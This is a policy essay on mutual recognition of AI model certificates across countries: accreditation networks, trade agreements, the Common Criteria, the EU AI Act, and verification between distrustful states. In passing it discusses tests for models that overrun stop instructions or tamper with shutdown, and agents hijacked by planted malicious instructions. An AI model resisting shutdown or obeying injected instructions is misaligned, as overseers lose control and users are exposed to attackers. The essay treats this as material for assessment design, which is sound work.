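The largest system for recognising assessors' competence belongs to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), an association of accreditation bodies. On 1 January 2026 it replaced two older associations, ILAC, which dealt mainly with laboratories, and IAF, which dealt with certification bodies. Accreditations under the old arrangements still count during the transition, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). In January Global ACI had 126 accreditation bodies as full members, and its arrangement covered the 11 kinds of work listed in *Global ACI Recognition* by EA, the European regional association. These include testing and product certification, both of which an assessor of AI models would need.

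The arrangement depends on the peer evaluations described earlier. According to ILAC, the examiners are generally senior staff of experienced accreditation bodies. Most evaluations go through regional associations, and evaluators from other regions examine the European association itself every four years. Under IAF's arrangement, a body that passed had to recognise the competence and impartiality of assessors accredited by the other signatories (IAF, *Evaluation Process*). Hong Kong's accreditation service (HKAS) says in its *FAQ / Information* that its partners treat its endorsed reports as having "the same technical validity" as their own.

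According to DAkkS (2026), the German accreditation body, mutual recognition follows only if a state refers to the arrangement in its law, or the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in a contract. The European association's slogan, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", is therefore too strong. Accreditation bodies can agree to trust each other's judgement, but they can't tell a ministry what to allow on its market. DAkkS made its own membership of Global ACI conditional on changes to that association's statutes, and became a full member only in September (Global ACI, 2026).

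*Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators republished by the Australian accreditation body NATA, contains a model clause that Global ACI drafted for anyone who wants to make the reference. The clause requires certificates from bodies accredited by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". The International Telecommunication Union already makes such a reference by recognising laboratories that signatories have accredited to test against its recommendations (ITU, 2026). A scheme for AI models could put the clause in its own rules, and hospitals and insurers could put it in their contracts. This needs no treaty, so it is probably the fastest way to get a certificate accepted abroad.

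The risk is that the arrangement treats all accredited assessors as equally reliable when they aren't. Suppose assessors in nine countries fail 75 per cent of false claims and those in a tenth fail only 25 per cent, while all of them fail 10 per cent of true ones. A developer with a false claim will go to the tenth country. The gap between the failure rates for false and true claims there is 15 percentage points, below the 20 that kept developers honest in the example at the beginning, so careful assessment in the other nine countries no longer protects anybody. Peer evaluators might not notice, because they mostly examine procedures. The scheme should therefore also require assessors in every country to pass the same proficiency tests with sealed models.

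### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Governments can also supply the legal reference by treaty. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has annexes for six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another), electrical safety, recreational craft, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Each side kept its own product rules, but a German laboratory could test a telephone against the American rules and the American regulator would accept the result.

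Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found over 130 mutual recognition agreements worldwide. Under these agreements, the importing country recognises only that named foreign bodies are competent to apply its rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues knew of only two arrangements under which countries accept each other's rules, one within the EU and the other between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration.

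In 2016, only the telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility annexes of the U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement were working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade originally expected. The recreational craft annex had not operated since 2006. Telecommunications companies had strong reasons to make recognition work, since their devices have to operate together and testing delays disrupt international supply chains. Recognition was also easier in this field because a radio interference reading does not depend on which country the test is done in. Even so, the two sides approved assessors by name, in a series of decisions listed in USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*.

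The other sectors failed largely because American regulators would not rely on assessors they had not examined themselves. The agency responsible for electrical safety at work wanted to approve each European laboratory under its own procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether each European country's inspectors of medicine factories were as good as its own, and didn't finish. The FDA had promised fairly little, as its annexes covered inspection reports and, for medical devices, certain product evaluations (Federal Register, 1998). The agreement's preamble also requires foreign procedures to give assurance equivalent to a party's own (*European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*), so a cautious agency could always ask for more evidence.

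In TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), American and European consumer groups objected that the medical devices annex of the US–EU agreement moved regulatory duties to private bodies in another country. They also warned that such agreements make standards harder to improve, because each side has to get the other to agree to changes. The second warning matters for AI because assessors may need new test tasks every few months.

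The EU and the United States revised the annex on medicines in 2017, after FDA staff had observed European auditors examining national inspectorates. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 member states, so the 2016 count is out of date. Nearly twenty years of treaty obligations had not persuaded the agency, but it changed its mind after watching the audits.

An agreement on AI should probably start with clauses that assessors check by counting, such as overruns in a fixed test harness, because these checks are the most like tests for radio interference. Auditing a developer's safety decisions is more like inspecting a factory, and would need years of joint visits before an agreement could cover it. Because the rival developers share a specification, assessors would need to learn only one set of requirements, an advantage that the 1998 agreement lacked. Correia de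 Brito and colleagues describe a separate EU–US agreement on marine equipment that had this advantage, because both sides had already aligned their rules through the International Maritime Organisation.

### Why the Common Criteria countries narrowed what they accept

Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's Common Criteria certificates. The arrangement had 33 participants in December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates, while others, such as Jordan and Belgium when they joined that month, only accept them. An AI scheme could also let countries accept certificates without issuing them, because most countries have many hospitals that will buy advanced models but too few experts to assess them.

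The Common Criteria grade evaluations by Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. The level describes how thoroughly the evaluator examined the product, not how secure the product is. At EAL 1, the evaluator mostly tests what the product does. At EAL 2, the developer also supplies some design information. At EAL 4, the evaluator examines source code, and EAL 7 requires a formal mathematical treatment of the design.

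Under the arrangement of 2000, members accepted each other's certificates up to EAL 4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, explains that under the version ratified in September 2014, members accept only certificates up to EAL 2 or certificates that follow a *collaborative protection profile*. Experts from several countries write each profile together, as a common set of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as firewalls. The United States and some other members had found that laboratories interpreted the higher levels differently, so an EAL 4 certificate from one country might not mean much in another. A smaller group of European countries kept accepting each other's certificates at higher levels for products such as smart cards, where their evaluators had worked together for years.

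This experience is relevant to the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Deeper audits are harder for other countries to accept because they rely more on the auditor's judgement, which a foreign authority can't easily check. Fixed tests with published tasks and logs are shallower but much easier to accept. A scheme could require every member country to recognise certificates for the common core, and let each country decide how much weight to give the deeper audits.

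The arrangement has an exception for national security. In what appears to be the older text, Common Criteria members may refuse to recognise a certificate when a product is meant to protect classified information, but "in respect of that application only". The European agreement, SOG-IS (1999), has nearly the same exception. An AI scheme will need one too, since no defence ministry will choose a model solely on a foreign assessor's certificate. Limiting the exception to the application concerned matters more for AI than for firewalls, because many officials regard advanced models as a security question in themselves. Without that limit, a government could also use the exception to reject a foreign model for hospitals and schools.

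### What European law accepts

The EU's AI Act does not provide for a certificate of conduct like the one described here. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models.

The provider of a high-risk system must show that it conforms before selling it. Providers usually do this themselves, but some systems, including certain biometric ones and many medical devices, must be assessed by a notified body. Article 39 lets assessors from outside the EU do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. The 1998 agreement has no annex for AI, and neither the United States nor China appears to have a newer agreement that would qualify. This has become less urgent because the amendments agreed in 2026 postpone the main duties for high-risk systems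 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

There are no notified bodies for general-purpose models. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk has to evaluate it, and the European Commission supervises. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it is not obliged to accept anyone's certificate. It may demand access through the model's interface or to its source code. It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

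A foreign assessment can still be of some use in the EU. Many leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which generally calls for qualified outside evaluators to examine the riskiest models and doesn't require the evaluators to be European. The code covers loss of control, so results from the shutdown test would be relevant. Legal effect is more likely to come through standards. If the European standards bodies adopted the core's tests in a *harmonised standard* and the Commission published a reference to it, the law would presume that a model meeting the standard complied with the duties the standard covers. This presumption would depend on the standard's text, not on who had issued the certificate, and the Commission could still investigate.

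### Networks, declarations and China's position

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member.

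Members have run several joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's openly published Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise tested agents for leaking sensitive information, helping with fraud, and hacking. These exercises come close to the proficiency tests that a shared scheme would need, though they were meant to improve methods, not to grade the institutes. In 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's capabilities, as well as which logs to keep. Members have not agreed to accept one another's verdicts. OpenAI would like national institutions to "recognize trusted evidence" from one another,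 and expects the Appia Foundation's specifications to give them a common technical language.

Governments have also issued two declarations. In one, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing before release and for qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate common standards and UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification". The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

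The United Kingdom, France, Japan and six other countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government.nl, 2026), along with nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a shared public repository, which would make it much easier for one country to use another's test data. They don't promise to accept each other's certificates. Developers are to follow standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country still decides for itself whether to accept a certificate. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

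China's accreditation body, CNAS, was a signatory of the arrangement that Global ACI took over, according to its entry on IAF's website. Chinese and American accreditation bodies therefore already formally trust each other's work, though not specifically on AI. China's market regulator also wants more mutual recognition with its partners in the Belt and Road programme and a regional trade agreement, including a model it calls "one-test, multiple-acceptance" (SESEC's *China Reports Major Progress in Quality Certification International Cooperation* (2026)). Those plans concern certification in general. In AI, China has proposed its own global cooperation organisation, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Two separate groups of countries, each with its own certificates, seem at least as likely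 as a single group that shares them.

### One certificate on its way abroad

A hypothetical certificate shows the limits of recognition between countries. In this example, an assessor in Virginia, accredited by the American body ANAB, certifies that a closed American model meets the shutdown clause. ANAB's *International Recognition* states that ANAB has signed Global ACI's arrangement. The example assumes that ANAB's accreditation covers tests of this kind, which is already a generous assumption for December 2026.

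| Who receives it | What they would accept | Where acceptance stops |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital in Ohio | The certificate, if its contract names the scheme | The certificate has no effect in law |
| DAkkS, the German accreditation body | The assessor's competence | DAkkS takes no view of the model |
| A hospital in Munich | The certificate, if its contract contains Global ACI's clause | If the model is part of a medical device, a European notified body may have to assess the device |
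| The European Commission | The test data, as evidence, if it wishes | It need not accept the verdict and can test the model itself |
| CNAS, the Chinese accreditation body | The assessor's competence, in principle | As with DAkkS, this doesn't extend to the model |
| The Cyberspace Administration of China | Probably nothing | A public service has to pass a Chinese security assessment and be on the Chinese register |

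A Commission official may read the Virginian certificate but does not have to. To make that more likely, the assessor should send the complete logs, the hashes and the results of its proficiency tests along with the verdict. The official could then apply a stricter limit, rerun a sample of the tasks, or check whether the service sold in Europe matches the certified snapshot. The last check is necessary because a developer may use a different system prompt or filter in Europe to comply with European law.

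The certificate is less useful in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so the regulator has no product to approve. Even if they did, it would not help much that CNAS, China's accreditation body, has signed the accreditation arrangements. China still requires many ordinary products, from cables to cars, to carry a mark that only bodies designated by its own regulator can grant.

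It is easier for an American assessor to certify a Chinese model than the reverse, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The assessor in Virginia could download the weights, run the shutdown test and certify the snapshot without asking anyone in China, but a Chinese assessor can't do this with a closed American model.

### When the two states do not trust each other

Accreditation and treaties depend on the other country's authorities at least trying to be honest. If the American government suspects that a Chinese assessor would pass any Chinese model if told to, or the Chinese government suspects that an American assessor would do the same for American models, a peer evaluation every four years won't reassure either government.

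*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance even if one is determined to cheat. It considers only uses involving thousands of AI chips, which include the development and mass use of advanced models. A state has to confirm that another state really used the models, data and code it declared, and that these have the required properties. The verifying state also has to rule out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

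Baker and colleagues find six largely independent layers of evidence that could answer these questions. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips ran. Network taps, vetted by both states, could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could compare power use with the declared work. The other three layers rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could start with little preparation. A state could probably still get round the hardware layers, because several of the necessary devices don't exist yet and nobody has tested the rest hard enough.

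A rough calculation shows how much the hardware would add. If each of the three layers that use people had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all three would miss it

0.7³ ≈ 34 per cent

of the time. Three further layers that each caught 80 per cent would reduce this to about 0.3 per cent. Both figures assume that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful for the first three, since a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also frighten the people it sends to interviews.

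Checks like network taps would be excessive for most clauses of a conduct specification, including one against flattering users. They would make sense for a clause on tampering with shutdown, if states came to see such tampering as a shared danger. Evidence about undeclared models would matter most for that clause, since a certificate covers only a declared model. Baker and colleagues also warn that such checks could expose secrets or concentrate power, and that following a technical rule doesn't guarantee the rule achieves its purpose.

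States could instead send *joint assessment teams*, in which assessors from both countries test the model together. Argentina and Brazil have done something similar since the early 1990s through a common nuclear agency, in which Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine ones. The table compares the options for a state's own developer, using invented figures in which the home assessor is lenient and the foreign one is hostile.

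| Who decides | False claims failed | True claims failed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home assessor, under mutual recognition | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| The foreign assessor alone | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| A joint team in which either side can fail the model | 88% | 33.5% | 54.5 |

The joint team is the best at separating honest developers from dishonest ones, but it also fails a third of the honest ones, which no developer would tolerate for long. The remedy is to let an assessor fail a model only for behaviour that the other side can reproduce from the logs. If this cut the hostile assessor's wrongful failures from 30 to 5 per cent without letting more false claims through, the joint team would fail only about 10 per cent of the true claims. The rule works for overruns, which are easy to repeat, but a rare act of tampering might not happen again in a thousand attempts,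 so the team would have to judge it from the original logs.

Countries that trust each other should prefer mutual recognition, because it is far cheaper and keeps foreign assessors away from a developer's servers. Other countries would need joint teams, which would have serious difficulty getting access to models. The American government restricts exports of advanced chips to China and is very unlikely to admit Chinese assessors to a data centre that holds an American developer's best model. Baker and colleagues mention small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure. A joint team could test a closed model on one of these if the developer agreed to put the model's weights there.

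A first exercise could avoid the obstacle by using published models, so that neither side would have to reveal a secret. An American and a Chinese institute could each take one open-weight model from either country, run the same 3,000 stop tasks on their own machines, and exchange all their logs. They would learn whether they count overruns in the same way. If they don't, there is little point in negotiating about network taps.

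### Differences that a common core leaves in place

Countries that trust each other's testing may still disagree about what a model should do. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. A Chinese assessor could accept the security test, since no government wants agents that attackers can hijack. It could not accept the test for party narratives, because under Chinese law public AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and some of the answers CAISI counted as faults may be ones the law requires.

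The Chinese requirement is no vaguer than its Western equivalents. In 2024, guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first and at most 5 per cent of the second. An assessor could check this more easily than OpenAI's rule about an "objective point of view". But even when a requirement is precise enough to check, two governments may still want the model to answer the same question differently.

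Countries can also use the arrangement suggested earlier for rival developers, a common core with separate annexes. The core would contain the clauses on stopping, tampering and hijacking, and each country's annex would contain its rules on political speech, privacy or advice to children. If a certificate gave a separate verdict for each clause, other countries could recognise it for the core alone.

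Sometimes a national rule will contradict the core. Suppose the core forbids a model from misleading its users about historical events, and a country's law requires the model to deny one. The developer will have to sell a different version there, with its own certificate. That certificate should record a failure on the honesty clause and name the law as the reason. This would look less diplomatic than an exemption, but it would let buyers in third countries see that the two versions behave differently. With an exemption, both certificates would have the same wording.

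Even the shutdown clause raises this kind of question, because it requires a model to obey an *authorised* person and countries disagree about who that is. One country may want its regulator to be able to stop any model on its territory, while another may see such an order from a foreign government as an attack. The test can avoid the question by naming the operator in each task, so that assessors everywhere count the same overruns. It would then show that the model stops for the operator, but not whose orders the operator must follow.
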